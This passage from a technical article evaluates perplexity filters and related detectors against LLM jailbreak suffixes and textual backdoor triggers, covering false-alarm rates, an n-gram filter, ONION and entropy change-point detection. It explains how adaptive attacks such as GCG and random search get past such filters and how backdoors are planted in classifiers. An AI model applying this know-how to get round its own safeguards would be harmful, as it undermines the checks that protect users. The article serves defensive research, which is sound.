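Researchers had repeatedly broken detectors of this kind in image recognition, even when the detectors' parameters were secret. Jain and colleagues expected the same to happen to a perplexity filter and were surprised that it did not. They attributed the difference to the amount of computation needed to search over text.

Someone attacking an image classifier can change every pixel by a tiny amount, and a single calculation may be enough to find the right direction. Text can't be changed by tiny amounts, so a search has to swap whole tokens and test the results. Each added requirement, such as low perplexity, leaves fewer acceptable strings. One paper estimates that existing attacks on language models take five to six orders of magnitude more computation than attacks on image classifiers. Its experiments allowed the attacker 513,000 model evaluations,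 the same number Zou and colleagues had used.

Jain and colleagues therefore proposed judging defences against attackers with a limited computing budget. By that standard, a filter that makes an attack take a hundred times as much computation is useful, even if it can still be beaten. Research on image attacks usually limits how much the attacker may change the picture, so that people won't notice the change, but this makes little sense for a chatbot because nobody inspects most prompts. Jain and colleagues also thought it reasonable for a provider to keep the details of its filter secret, as Apple does with Face ID. I would guess that secrecy helps a perplexity filter less than it helps most filters, since any competent language model tends to assign gibberish a low probability.

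*An Interpretable N-gram Perplexity Threat Model for Large Language Model Jailbreaks* notes that many later attacks produce fluent text. This weakens the argument that the filter is protected by how much computation an attacker needs to find a prompt that passes it.

### The cost to ordinary users

To measure false alarms, Jain and colleagues ran both filters on AlpacaEval, a collection of ordinary instructions for testing chat models. It has 805 prompts from several public sources, according to *NEFTune* (2023). The table gives the share of prompts each filter flagged.

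| Reference model | Plain filter | Windowed filter |
|---|---|---|
| Vicuna | 11.1% | 14.8% |
| Falcon | 2.7% | 3.9% |
| Guanaco | 5.7% | 16.2% |
| ChatGLM | 4.4% | 2.5% |
| MPT | 7.6% | 7.1% |
| Average | 6.3% | 8.9% |

Jain and colleagues round this to about one prompt in ten and call such a loss untenable. Variation between models is also a problem. With the same prompts and rule for setting the threshold, the windowed filter flagged 2.5 percent of the prompts under one model and 16.2 percent under another.

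The likely cause is the choice of calibration text. AdvBench requests are short commands in plain English, and even the most unusual of them is fairly ordinary. *Exploring and Developing a Pre-Model Safeguard with Draft Models* (2026) reports a similar result for a perplexity filter, which had an accuracy of 0.88 on harmless prompts, some of them from AlpacaEval, and so flagged 12 percent of them. The paper's proposed safeguard reached 0.98 on the same prompts.

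### Why most flags are wrong

When attacks are rare, precision depends mostly on the false positive rate. If b is the share of prompts that are attacks, r the recall and f the false positive rate, then

precision = r·b / (r·b + f·(1 − b))

Suppose that one prompt in a thousand is an attack, and that the plain filter catches 99 percent of attacks and flags 6.3 percent of harmless prompts. Out of a million prompts, 1,000 are attacks and the filter catches 990 of them. It also flags 62,937 of the 999,000 harmless ones. Only 990 of 63,927 flags are right, or about 1.5 percent. Perfect recall would barely help, since it would add ten correct flags. Lowering the false positive rate helps a great deal:

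| False positive rate | Harmless prompts flagged per million | Share of flags that are attacks |
|---|---|---|
| 8.9% | 88,911 | 1.1% |
| 6.3% | 62,937 | 1.5% |
| 1% | 9,990 | 9.0% |
| 0.1% | 999 | 49.8% |
| 0.01% | 100 | 90.8% |

The table keeps recall at 99 percent throughout, which is generous, because a stricter threshold normally misses more attacks.

The same problem arises in computer security, where Axelsson's *The Base-rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000) showed that, under reasonable assumptions, the false alarm rate is the limiting factor for a system that detects break-ins. Developers of detectors for language models have since adopted much stricter targets than 6.3 percent. *PromptShield* (Jacob, Alzahrani and colleagues, 2025) compared detectors of prompt injection (instructions that an attacker hides in text an application will process) at a false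 positive rate of 0.1 percent. At that rate, its own detector caught 65.3 percent of attacks, and PromptGuard, a prominent earlier detector, caught 9.4 percent.

Trained classifiers can do much better on the jailbreaks they are built for. In *JailbreaksOverTime*, Piet, Chow and colleagues (2025) collected 3,900 jailbreaks and 19,650 harmless prompts from ten months of 2023. Their classifier, retrained every week on its own labels, caught 99.7 percent of the jailbreaks at a false positive rate of 0.1 percent. They left GCG out of the main test because they considered optimised attacks less common, resource-intensive and dependent on expertise. If they are right, the one-in-a-thousand figure makes a perplexity filter look better than it is. If only a tenth of those attacks are GCG-like and the rest are readable prose that the filter can't detect, the share of flags that are correct drops from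 1.5 percent to about 0.16 percent.

*Beyond AUROC* (2026), which studies detectors that read a model's internal state, recommends reporting the detection rate for each family of attack at a strict false positive budget, reporting the false positive rate on realistic traffic, and treating the calibration data as part of the detector's security configuration. By that standard, the weak point in the 2023 test is that it used AdvBench to set the thresholds. The test doesn't show how far above the thresholds the GCG prompts scored, so higher thresholds might have spared many harmless prompts without missing many attacks.

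### Further checks for flagged prompts

Jain and colleagues suggested passing flagged prompts to other defences, or using the flags as one signal in a wider effort to find malicious users. They did not recommend refusing every flagged prompt.

Paraphrasing, another defence they tested, has a second model rewrite the prompt before the protected model reads it. The rewrite tends to drop the gibberish. Paraphrasing cut the attack success rate from 79 to 5 percent on Vicuna and from 96 to 33 percent on Guanaco, close to the rates for plain requests. But it also lowered the quality of answers to harmless prompts by about 10 percent on Vicuna and 15 percent on Guanaco. Paraphrasing only the flagged prompts reduces this loss. The plain filter flagged 11 percent of harmless prompts on Vicuna, so a 10 percent loss on those alone averages about 1 percent overall. A user whose harmless prompt is flagged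 gets a slightly worse answer instead of a refusal.

A second check can also raise precision. Suppose it catches 90 percent of the attacks it sees, wrongly flags 1 percent of harmless prompts, and makes its mistakes independently of the perplexity filter. Applied to the 63,927 flagged prompts, it flags 891 attacks and 629 harmless prompts, so 59 percent of its flags are correct. Applied to all million prompts, it would flag 900 attacks and 9,990 harmless prompts, so only 8 percent of its flags would be correct, and it would run about sixteen times as often.

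Counting flags per user works on the same principle. At a false positive rate of 6.3 percent, a harmless user who sends ten prompts has about a one in 5,000 chance of triggering five or more flags, if the flags are independent. Flags from the same user often aren't independent, though. A programmer who pastes in error messages all day may trigger a flag nearly every time, so a provider should look at what the user sent before acting on the count.

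*Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (2024) also concludes that perplexity filtering could be useful alongside other defences but is not practical alone. It tested a different automated attack, BEAST, against Qwen2.5 models. The attack raised the average perplexity in only 9 of 21 examples and the maximum in only 2, and both measures varied so much from text to text that any single threshold would have misclassified many texts.

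When the perplexity filter runs first, the second check covers only the prompts that the filter flags, so an attack that scores below the threshold reaches the model without a second check. To protect against readable jailbreaks, a provider has to run another check on all of its traffic, and the perplexity filter then saves computation only on attacks that look like gibberish.

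## A filter built from counts of word pairs

A perplexity filter can use a table of counts, as the first language models did, instead of a neural network. Valentyn Boreiko, Alexander Panfilov and colleagues presented such a filter in *An Interpretable N-gram Perplexity Threat Model for Large Language Model Jailbreaks* at the International Conference on Machine Learning in 2025. It scores a prompt by how often its neighbouring tokens occur together in about one trillion tokens of ordinary text. They built it mainly to compare attacks on equal terms, but their work also corrected the hopeful result of 2023, because attacks adapted to the new filter kept most of their success.

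### Probabilities from counts

The simplest way to estimate how likely one word is to follow another is to count how often it does. *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2025) gives an example based on 9,332 sentences that people addressed to a restaurant guide for Berkeley, California. "I" occurs 2,533 times and "want" follows it 827 times, so the estimated probability of "want" after "I" is 827/2,533, or 0.33. A model of this kind uses only the previous word to predict the next one.

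Counting breaks down for pairs that never occur. In the restaurant sentences "to" never follows "I", so its estimated probability is zero and its surprisal is infinite. One such pair would give any text that contained it an infinite perplexity. The usual remedy, called smoothing, sets aside a little probability for pairs that the corpus happens not to contain. Boreiko and colleagues add one to every count:

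p(b | a) = (C(a, b) + 1) / (C(a) + V)

C(a, b) is the number of times token b directly follows token a, C(a) is the number of times a occurs, and V is the size of the vocabulary, here 32,000 tokens. Adding V to the denominator makes the probabilities of all possible next tokens sum to 1.

Smoothing distorts the probabilities much more in a small corpus than in a large one. The restaurant sentences have a vocabulary of 1,446 words, so adding one to every count lowers the probability of "want" after "I" from 0.33 to 828/3,979, or 0.21, and raises that of "to" from zero to 1/3,979. In a trillion tokens with a vocabulary of 32,000, the average vocabulary item occurs about 31 million times, so adding 32,000 to the denominator changes the result by about a tenth of a percent.

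The trillion tokens come from Dolma, an open collection of three trillion tokens for training language models. According to *Dolma* (2024), it contains English web documents, scientific papers, program code, public-domain books, social media and encyclopedic text. GPT-2 gives high scores to much harmless code, but a table built from Dolma should do so less often because it includes counts of common pairs in code. The filter is likely to work less well on languages other than English.

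Boreiko and colleagues also tried counting sequences of three or more tokens, which carry more grammar than pairs, using the software described in *Infini-gram* (2024), which looks up sequences of any length in a trillion-token corpus. They settled on pairs, probably because a trillion tokens are too few to cover most triples. A vocabulary of 32,000 tokens allows about 1.02 billion different pairs, so a trillion tokens provide nearly a thousand observations of each on average. The same vocabulary allows 33 trillion different triples, and a trillion tokens could cover only 3 percent of them even if none recurred. Many sensible triples would therefore be missing from the table along with the senseless ones.

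### The rolling window and the threshold

The filter computes perplexity over every stretch of eight consecutive tokens, moving forward one token at a time. For the window that starts at token i, the score is

PPL(i) = exp( −(1/8) · Σ ln p(xⱼ | xⱼ₋₁) ), with j running from i to i + 7

and the filter rejects the prompt if any window exceeds the threshold. Because the windows overlap, a short suffix cannot escape by falling across two chunks, as it could with the 2023 filter.

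Boreiko and colleagues set the threshold at 38,276, which lets through 99.9 percent of real text. This is far higher than GPT-2 thresholds of 400 or 1,000, partly because a table of word pairs uses much less context and so predicts all text less accurately. The window is also short, so a couple of odd tokens can dominate the score.

Even so, the threshold is lenient in absolute terms. An untrained model with this vocabulary would give every text a perplexity of 32,000. The threshold is about 20 percent higher, so a window fails only when the table predicts its tokens worse than the untrained model would.

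Random tokens can still fail the filter. The uniform model spreads its probability evenly, while the table puts most of it on observed pairs and leaves very little for the rest. If a occurs 31 million times and b never follows it, the smoothed probability of b after a is about 1 in 31 million, a surprisal of 17.3 nats. Eight such pairs total 138 nats, far over the threshold, which corresponds to an average of 10.55 nats per token, or 84.4 nats for a window of eight tokens.

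The table below shows how many odd pairs a window can contain without being flagged. It assumes that each of the other pairs has a surprisal of 5 nats, close to the 5.1 nats implied by the perplexity of 170 that Jurafsky and Martin report for a word-pair model on newspaper text. It also assumes that the first token of each odd pair occurs 31 million times in the corpus.

| Times the odd pair occurs in the corpus | Surprisal (nats) | Odd pairs a window can hold and still pass |
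|---|---|---|
| Never | 17.3 | 3 |
| 10 | 14.9 | 4 |
| 100 | 12.6 | 5 |
| 1,000 | 10.3 | 8 (all of them) |

A rare surname or a typing error produces only one or two odd pairs, so the window passes easily. A window fails only if it contains several pairs that appear rarely or never in a trillion tokens, all within eight tokens of each other. Such windows are common in gibberish suffixes and rare in ordinary writing.

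### Reasons for counting

With a single table of word-pair counts and a single vocabulary, a prompt has the same score whichever model receives it. The 2023 filters used each protected model's own probabilities, which makes it hard to tell whether an attack on one model is stranger than an attack on another.

A pair table is also easy to inspect. When a neural model gives a prompt a perplexity of 3,000, an engineer can see which tokens were surprising but not why. If a customer complains that a pair filter refused a harmless message, the engineer can explain the refusal by listing the pairs in the rejected window, looking up how often each one occurs, and finding where it appears in the corpus.

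The table needs no graphics processor. Storing an eight-byte number for each of the 1.02 billion possible pairs takes about 8 gigabytes, and scoring a token takes one lookup and a logarithm. People who clean web text for training language models also often screen documents with KenLM, a fast toolkit for n-gram models (those based on counts of short word sequences), because running a neural network over trillions of tokens would take too much computing power.

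Finally, a filter built from pair counts avoids some weaknesses of a neural reference model. A search aimed at a neural model may find strings that it scores as likely for no reason a person could identify. Neural models are also known to score repeated text as likely, because they can predict later copies of a sequence from the first. The counts in a pair table do not change with the prompt, so every copy gets the same score as the first.

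A filter that looks back only one token can miss text that is made entirely of common pairs but makes no sense. Jurafsky and Martin print a nonsensical sentence in which each step is plausible. It was generated at random by a model of word triples trained on Jane Austen and begins "'You are uniformly charming!' cried he, with a smile of associating and now". A pair table would not flag text like that, but a large neural model would. This is the main argument for self-perplexity, the score that the protected model itself assigns. It is based on the whole prompt and takes almost no extra computation.

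### Perplexity as a rule for comparing attacks

Boreiko and colleagues use the filter as part of a threat model, which defines what an attacker is allowed to do. They count an attack as successful only if the prompt passes the filter and the model gives a harmful answer.

A rule like this is needed because published success rates measure different things. One method may reach a high rate with strings that a trivial filter would stop, while another reaches a lower rate with readable prose. Jain and colleagues had proposed limiting the attacker's computing budget. The perplexity rule instead limits the input, as research on image attacks does. It requires that the prompt could plausibly occur in real text, whether or not a person would notice the attack, and a provider can check this with very little computation.

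Many of the attacks in such comparisons are fluent attacks, which read as ordinary language and so have ordinary perplexity. Alshaalan and Rodrigues (2026), in *Detecting Fluent Optimization-Based Adversarial Prompts via Sequential Entropy Changes*, describe several ways to produce them. One method writes a suffix from left to right and favours readable tokens, another trains a smaller language model to write suffixes, a third keeps several promising candidates at each step (beam search), and a fourth recombines the best candidates, as a genetic algorithm does. They also mention attacks that leave out the suffix and rewrite the request itself in persuasive terms. *Guarding the Guardrails* (2025), a classification of jailbreaks, adds methods in which one language model reasons about how to revise a prompt aimed at another. AutoDAN is the name of two separate methods, the left-to-right one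 and a genetic one.

Random search, like GCG, does not aim at fluency by default. It tries random changes and keeps those that help. *TeleAI-Safety* (2025) describes a version in which the searched suffix follows a template adapted to the target model.

### What the filter stopped

The filter worked against attacks that did not account for it, because gibberish suffixes contain so many unseen word pairs that even the lenient threshold rejects them. This agrees with every earlier test on GCG, and it means that an attacker gains nothing by copying a published string.

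Boreiko and colleagues then adapted the attacks to the threat model, so that the search took the filter into account. The table gives attack success rates averaged over the safety-trained models they tested.

| Attack | Success without the filter | Success with the filter, after adaptation |
|---|---|---|
| GCG | 0.28 | 0.24 |
| Random search | 0.89 | 0.82 |

Under the limit, GCG's success rate fell by about a seventh and random search's by about a twelfth. Both methods normally produce gibberish, yet they still did better than the attacks designed to be fluent, whose success rates averaged between 0.10 and 0.19. Boreiko and colleagues likewise found that attacks in which a language model writes the prompts are significantly weaker than attacks that search over tokens.

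The gap between 0.24 and 0.19 is small, and a different selection of models might close it, but the gap between 0.82 and 0.19 is large. The suffix may not account for all of the random-search figure, however. If the attack includes a template in readable prose, as in the version *TeleAI-Safety* describes, part of its success comes from text that no perplexity filter would flag. The comparison is still fair for complete attacks, but it is weaker evidence of how much a searched string can achieve on its own when it has to stay within the limit.

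Without any filter, GCG's success rate of 0.28 is already far below its 2023 rates on Vicuna and Guanaco. Boreiko and colleagues report more generally that success rates on modern safety-trained models are lower than earlier work had suggested. The choice of target explains some of this, since Guanaco answered many harmful requests even without a suffix. On models that refuse more reliably, safety training limits GCG more than the filter does, since the filter lowers the success rate by only four more points once the attack has adapted.

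### What became of the 2023 optimism

In 2023, Jain and colleagues concluded that a search could not combine low perplexity with a working attack, but they limited this conclusion to existing search methods. They wrote that the defence succeeded "even in the white-box setting (with currently available optimizers)", meaning against an attacker who knows every detail of the system. They left it to future research to show whether stronger search methods would appear or whether filters really were more effective for language than they had been for images. Jonas Geiping is an author of both this paper and the later one, which partly answers that question.

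The answer is mostly discouraging, but the two tests differ in the strictness of the filter as well as the strength of the search. The 2023 windowed filter flagged 8.9 percent of harmless instructions, whereas the pair-count filter flags only 0.1 percent of real text. An attack that passes the pair-count filter might well have failed the windowed one, and the looser limit probably explains much of the recovery of GCG, which appears in both studies.

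The earlier conclusion still doesn't hold, because the filter that seemed to resist an informed attacker flagged too many harmless prompts to be used on all traffic. At a threshold users can tolerate, the filter is loose enough for the search to succeed. Random search is the stronger method that the 2023 paper had allowed for, and its success rate of 0.82 leaves little doubt that a capable attacker can get past a filter of this kind at this setting.

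The filter is still useful against people who don't adapt their attacks, and they may be the majority. It takes so little compute that it may be worth running just to reject copied gibberish. It should not be considered protection against anyone who has studied it, because the table is simple enough that anyone can count word pairs in a public corpus and get much the same scores.

### Tightening the threshold

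A provider could respond by lowering the threshold. Boreiko and colleagues found that a lower threshold makes the attacks succeed less often but also rejects more ordinary text.

With the figures used earlier (5 nats for an ordinary pair and 17.3 for an unseen one), a threshold of 10,000 allows two unseen pairs in a window, a threshold of 1,000 allows one, and a threshold of 500 allows none. A threshold of 500 would severely limit an attacker, but it would also reject any message with a new product name or an unusual misspelling. Text whose ordinary pairs score a little more than 5 nats would come close to failing even with no unseen pairs.

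As with any windowed filter, more prompts are affected than the share of rejected windows suggests. A 100-token prompt has 93 windows of eight tokens. A single odd spot makes about eight consecutive windows fail, so the failures come in clusters. If these clusters fall at random, the share of prompts with at least one is roughly as follows.

| Share of windows above the threshold | Share of 100-token prompts rejected |
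|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1.2% |
| 1% | 11% |
| 5% | 44% |

A limit that rejects one window in a hundred would thus reject about one in nine prompts of moderate length, a worse rate than the 2023 filter had on ordinary instructions. This estimate ignores the tendency of odd tokens to cluster in certain documents, such as a page of code or a list of chemical names. The real share of rejected prompts would be lower, but the rejections would be more concentrated on particular users, for whom the filter would be close to unusable.

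### Using the model's own perplexity instead

The threat model does not depend on counting word pairs, and Boreiko and colleagues also consider a version that uses the protected model's own perplexity instead. The attack prompt must still score below a threshold that nearly all real text meets, and the model must still give a harmful answer.

The change gives up the common scale, so two attacks with the same score on different models are no longer equally strange. A comparison between models then mixes how easily each one can be made to give harmful answers with how strict its own filter is. This hardly matters for a provider protecting a single model, and the new score has the advantage of accounting for context better. For research that ranks attacks across many models, the table of word-pair counts is the more sensible choice.

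Self-perplexity would catch nonsense made of common word pairs, which the table would miss, so it leaves an attacker fewer options. It has no such advantage against text that makes sense. When Alshaalan and Rodrigues paired a mixture of fluent and gibberish attacks with harmless prompts chosen to have similar perplexities, the models' own whole-prompt scores separated attacks from harmless prompts no better than chance.

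### What the rare pairs show

The table lists a count and a source for each pair, so it can also show what kind of text a successful attack is made of. Boreiko and colleagues found that effective attacks rely on infrequent pairs. Some never occur in real text, and others occur rarely and mainly in one part of the corpus, such as Reddit posts or program code.

A limit on perplexity pushes attacks towards rare pairs and away from absent ones. By the estimate above, a window within the limit can hold only three absent pairs but can consist entirely of pairs that each occur a thousand times. A pair that occurs a thousand times in a trillion tokens is still very rare, and a person would find a string of such pairs very odd.

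The sources of these pairs are indirect evidence about a model's training data. A model that responds strongly to a pair found almost only in code was presumably trained on code containing that pair. This evidence has some value because companies seldom publish the text they train on, although the counts come from Dolma and not from the data of the model under attack. It may also point to a gap in safety training, which mostly uses conversations in plain language and may do little to teach a model how to respond to fragments that resemble forum posts or source files.

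At least part of the pattern could have a simpler explanation. Code and forum posts contain many unusual word pairs, so a search for rare pairs that exist in the corpus will tend to find them there, whether or not the model is weaker on such text. Testing this would require comparing the sources of the pairs in successful attacks with the sources of rare pairs in general. If Reddit supplies a fifth of the pairs in both groups, its appearance in the attacks is not evidence that the model is weaker on Reddit text.

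## Finding where the unusual stretch begins

A fixed window works best when it is about as long as the unusual stretch, but nobody knows that length in advance. When Alshaalan and Rodrigues tried windows of 1, 5, 10, 15 and 20 tokens on six chat models, the best length was 1 token for two of the models, 10 for three and 15 for one. Some methods instead estimate where the unusual stretch starts and ends. A program can then delete that stretch and answer the rest.

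### Removing one word at a time

An early method of this kind defends against backdoors. To plant a backdoor, an attacker adds altered examples to a model's training data. The trained model behaves normally unless its input contains a trigger, such as a meaningless word, in which case it gives the output the attacker chose. A company that uses a ready-made classifier may never see its training data, but it can check each text before passing it to the classifier.

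Qi, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *ONION*, proposed doing this with GPT-2. They compute the perplexity p₀ of the whole sentence, then remove word i and compute the perplexity pᵢ of what remains. The word's suspicion score is

fᵢ = p₀ − pᵢ

A word inserted into a sentence at random is improbable and makes the following words harder to predict, so removing it should lower the perplexity sharply. Qi and colleagues' program deletes every word whose removal lowers the perplexity by more than a threshold, then passes the remaining text to the classifier. They set the threshold as low as they could without hurting accuracy on normal text.

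One of their examples is "I really love cf this 3D movie", where "cf" is the trigger. Suppose the sentence has a perplexity of 900 (the numbers here are invented). Removing "cf" lowers it to 150, removing "3D" lowers it to 780, and removing "really" raises it to 940. Each word's suspicion score is the drop in perplexity when it is removed, so the scores are 750, 120 and −40. A threshold of 200 removes only "cf", while a threshold of 100 removes "3D" as well.

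They tested the method on film reviews, tweets and news articles, with two kinds of classifier and five ways of planting the backdoor. On average, it lowered the attack success rate by 56 percentage points and accuracy on normal text by about one point. The table shows how often the attacks still worked on BERT, a widely used language model, after the filter cleaned the text. Without the filter, every attack in the table succeeded at least 93 percent of the time.

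| Trigger | Film reviews | Tweets | News |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rare words | 38% | 53% | 52% |
| Words of middling frequency | 33% | 23% | 13% |
| Common words | 39% | 23% | 13% |
| One fixed sentence | 76% | 59% | 37% |

For the film reviews with a rare trigger word, Qi and colleagues also found that the filter removed the trigger from 690 of 912 sentences, or 76 percent. Whenever the trigger stayed, the backdoor worked. When the filter removed the trigger, the classifier still gave the attacker's label 18 percent of the time. Some of those cases must be ordinary mistakes, since the classifier also mislabels about 9 percent of normal reviews.

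Only 56 percent of the deleted words were triggers, and most of the others were rare words. Accuracy was 90 percent on normal sentences that lost no words and about 82 percent on those that lost at least one. The filter lowered overall accuracy by less than a point, so most of that gap probably exists because sentences with rare words are harder to classify.

The method works poorly when the trigger is a whole sentence. Deleting one word from a fluent inserted sentence hardly makes the text easier to predict, so no single word gets a high score. The method also fails when the trigger is a grammatical pattern. *Defense Against Syntactic Textual Backdoor Attacks with Token Substitution* (2024) notes that changes in perplexity don't reveal such triggers, because the attacker has inserted nothing that could be removed.

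The method also works less well on long texts. Suppose ordinary words have a surprisal of 4 nats each and the trigger has 12. In a 20-word text, removing the trigger lowers the perplexity from 81.5 to 54.6, a score of 27. In a 300-word text, it lowers the perplexity from 56.1 to 54.6, a score of 1.5, which is hard to distinguish from the scores of harmless words. *Defending against Insertion-based Textual Backdoor Attacks via Attribution* (2023) found that the method could not defend a classifier of long film reviews at all. The method also needs one pass through GPT-2 for every word, which took 1.52 seconds per text on average.

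### Labelling every token

A GCG suffix is a run of strange tokens, so it makes sense to judge neighbouring tokens together. Hu, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Token-Level Adversarial Prompt Detection Based on Perplexity Measures and Contextual Information*, do this with a single pass through the reference model. Their method labels each token xᵢ as normal (cᵢ = 0) or adversarial (cᵢ = 1), and chooses the labels for the whole prompt at once.

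They compare two explanations of each token. If the token is normal, its probability p₀,ᵢ is the one that the language model gives it after the preceding tokens. If it is adversarial, they treat it as a random draw from all printable tokens, so its probability p₁,ᵢ is one divided by the number of printable tokens. An automated search doesn't really choose tokens this way, but the assumption keeps the calculation simple. The method picks the labels that minimise

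Σ −[ (1 − cᵢ) · ln p₀,ᵢ + cᵢ · ln p₁,ᵢ ] + λ · Σ |cᵢ₊₁ − cᵢ| + μ · Σ cᵢ

The first sum is the total surprisal of the prompt under the chosen labels. The second adds a penalty of λ each time the label changes, which favours long runs of the same label. The last adds μ for every adversarial label, so a negative μ makes such labels more likely. By default, λ is 20 and μ is −1. The first token has no context and nearly always has high surprisal, so Hu and colleagues set its two probabilities equal.

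In a hypothetical vocabulary of 1,100 printable tokens, a uniformly random token has a surprisal of 7 nats. With μ at −1, labeling a token adversarial adds 6 nats to the total that the method minimizes, and labeling it normal adds the token's own surprisal. The adversarial label therefore lowers the total only for tokens above 6 nats, and the method uses it only where the reduction exceeds the penalty for changing labels.

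| Stretch of text | Saving from adversarial labels | Charge for label changes | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| One rare surname in mid-sentence, 14 nats | 8 | 40 | Normal |
| 20-token suffix, mean 9 nats | 60 | 20 | Adversarial |
| 5-token suffix, mean 9 nats | 15 | 20 | Normal |
| 20-token fluent suffix, mean 5 nats | −20 | 20 | Normal |
| Entire 12-token harmless message, mean 7 nats | 12 | 0 | Adversarial |

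Marking a surname in mid-sentence as unusual takes two label changes, one on each side, while marking a suffix that runs to the end takes only one. The penalty on label changes also keeps a suffix from being split. If the suffix contains a common token with a surprisal of 2 nats, labeling that token normal would save 4 nats but add 40 in penalties.

The penalty applies only where the label changes, so it does not prevent the method from flagging a message that is surprising from beginning to end, such as a short question in a language the reference model predicts poorly (last row of the table). With λ at infinity, every prompt would have a single label and the method would be a whole-prompt perplexity filter, whereas with λ at zero it would judge each token alone.

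The program finds the best of the 2ⁿ ways to label n tokens without trying them all. It reads the prompt from left to right and tracks the lowest total penalty so far for a labelling that ends in "normal" and for one that ends in "adversarial". At each new token, it updates each total by either keeping the previous label or switching labels and adding λ, whichever gives the lower result. At the end, it takes the lower total and traces the choices back to the start. The number of steps grows in proportion to the length of the prompt.

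A second version of the method produces probabilities. It gives every possible labelling a weight of e raised to minus its cost, and the probability that a token is adversarial is the share of the total weight that belongs to labellings marking it as adversarial. The probability of there being no adversarial tokens was 9.8 × 10⁻²⁸ for one GCG prompt and 0.99997 for the same request without the suffix. These figures depend on treating a suffix as a string of independent random draws, so they should not be read as real odds.

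### How well the labels fit

Hu and colleagues tested both versions on 107 GCG prompts and 107 requests without suffixes. Both versions classified every prompt correctly, whether the reference model was the smallest GPT-2, with 124 million parameters, or a Llama 2 model with 13 billion. The choice of reference model mattered more for how accurately the labels marked the suffix.

| Reference model | λ and μ | Token precision | Token recall | Overlap |
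|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, 124 million parameters | Default | 0.892 | 0.984 | 0.879 |
| GPT-2, 124 million parameters | Tuned | 0.994 | 0.959 | 0.954 |
| Llama 2, 7 billion parameters | Tuned | 0.999 | 0.998 | 0.997 |

The figures are for the version that minimises an objective function. Overlap is the number of tokens in both the true and the labelled suffix, divided by the number in at least one of them. With the default settings, about one in nine flagged tokens belonged to the request rather than the suffix.

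The tuned results are probably a little optimistic. Hu and colleagues tried 41 values of λ and 21 of μ for each model, kept the pair with the best overlap, and do not mention using separate prompts for this search. The perfect separation of whole prompts is less affected, since the default settings also achieved it.

The test shows little about false alarms. The method made no errors on the 107 prompts without suffixes, but a sample that small is statistically compatible with an actual false positive rate of almost 3 percent. These prompts were also all short requests in plain English, the easiest kind of text to classify as normal using GPT-2. Hu and colleagues report no tests on code, mathematics or other languages, which had high perplexity in Alon and Kamfonas's data. The machine-made prompts all came from GCG, and Hu and colleagues acknowledge that they may need to revise the method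 if attackers generate prompts in another way.

### Adding up shifts in entropy

The labelling method relies on the suffix being improbable, so it doesn't work on fluent suffixes. Alshaalan and Rodrigues (International Conference on Machine Learning, 2026) instead look for a change within the prompt. Their method, CPD Online, tracks the entropy of the model's next-token predictions and raises an alarm when entropy rises and stays high. CPD stands for change-point detection, which means finding where a series of measurements starts to behave differently.

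A suffix can raise entropy without containing improbable tokens. When the model spreads probability over many plausible next tokens, a search can choose freely among them while keeping the text fluent. Each token then has moderate surprisal, but entropy stays high for longer than it would in an ordinary question.

The method first estimates normal entropy from the system prompt, the fixed instructions that a developer places before every user's message. The baseline is the median entropy of the prompt's tokens. The spread is the median distance from that baseline, multiplied by 1.4826 to make it equal to the standard deviation if the values follow a bell curve. Using medians keeps a few extreme tokens from distorting either number. For example, if a very short system prompt had entropies of 1.0, 2.0, 2.5, 3.0 and 6.0 nats, the baseline would be 2.5 and the spread 0.74, and replacing the 6.0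 with 60 would change neither.

Each token of the user's message then gets a standardised value, its entropy minus the baseline, divided by the spread. A token with an entropy of 3.3 nats would score 1.08 in this example. The method adds these values up with a CUSUM (cumulative sum), a technique that E. S. Page published in 1954 for inspecting a continuous process. The running total W starts at zero, and token t with standardised value Zₜ changes it to

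Wₜ = max(0, Wₜ₋₁ + Zₜ − k)

The slack k is subtracted at every step and is zero in the main experiments. The running total W cannot fall below zero, so a long stretch of ordinary text does not delay the detection of a later rise. An alarm occurs when W reaches a threshold h, and the estimated start of the unusual stretch is the token right after the last one where W was zero.

With no slack and a threshold of 4, seven tokens might give these totals:

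| Token | Standardised entropy | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| 2 | −0.5 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 4 | 1.0 | 1.1 |
| 5 | 1.2 | 2.3 |
| 6 | 0.8 | 3.1 |
| 7 | 1.1 | 4.2 (alarm) |

The alarm comes at token 7. The total is last zero at token 2, so the estimated start is token 3, one token before the values clearly rise. No value is above 2, so a filter that looked for single tokens above that threshold would find nothing. With a slack of 0.5, the last zero would be at token 3 and the estimated start at token 4, but the total would reach only 2.1 by token 7, which is not yet enough for an alarm.

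The real thresholds are much higher. For the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2, Alshaalan and Rodrigues use a threshold of 43.9 in their example plots. A suffix that raises entropy by one unit per token would need 44 tokens to reach it, and one that raises entropy by three units per token would need 15. In the plots, the total rises abruptly for GCG and more gradually for the fluent attacks, but it keeps returning to zero for harmless prompts.

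With zero slack, a long harmless prompt can trigger a false alarm. Even if the standardised values average zero, their sum typically moves away from zero in proportion to the square root of the prompt's length. If the values were independent with a standard deviation of 1, the total would take about 2,000 tokens on average to reach the threshold of 43.9. If a user's document had slightly higher entropy than the system prompt, say by 0.1 units per token, the total would reach the threshold in about 440 tokens. Positive slack prevents this drift, but it also reduced performance on the benchmark. Average F1 over the six models was 0.77 with a slack of 0.5, 0.81 with no slack and 0.85 with a slack of −0.5, which adds to the total at every step and makes the drift worse.

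### A benchmark matched on perplexity

To test the method, Alshaalan and Rodrigues assembled 1,012 attacks for each of six open chat models (two sizes each of Llama 2, Vicuna and Qwen2.5). Each attack is a harmful request followed by a machine-generated suffix. The suffixes come from GCG (200), two different methods named AutoDAN, one that writes left to right and one that uses a genetic algorithm (200 each), AdvPrompter, which trains a smaller model to write them (312), and BEAST, which uses beam search (100).

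They drew 1,012 harmless prompts from two sources, questions in many languages and a collection of general instructions. They scored these with each model and chose prompts so that the distribution of perplexity matched that of the left-to-right AutoDAN, AdvPrompter and BEAST attacks. Whole-prompt perplexity therefore had an AUROC between 0.46 and 0.51 on all six models. This result follows from the matching and is not evidence about how perplexity performs on real traffic. The matching does mean that a detector must use something other than whole-prompt perplexity to separate these attacks from the harmless prompts.

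For each model, the table compares CPD Online with the window length that had the highest F1. The attacks and harmless prompts are equal in number, so a filter that flagged everything would have an F1 of 0.67.

| Model | F1, best window | F1, CPD Online | AUROC, best window | AUROC, CPD Online |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 0.74 | 0.82 | 0.77 | 0.88 |
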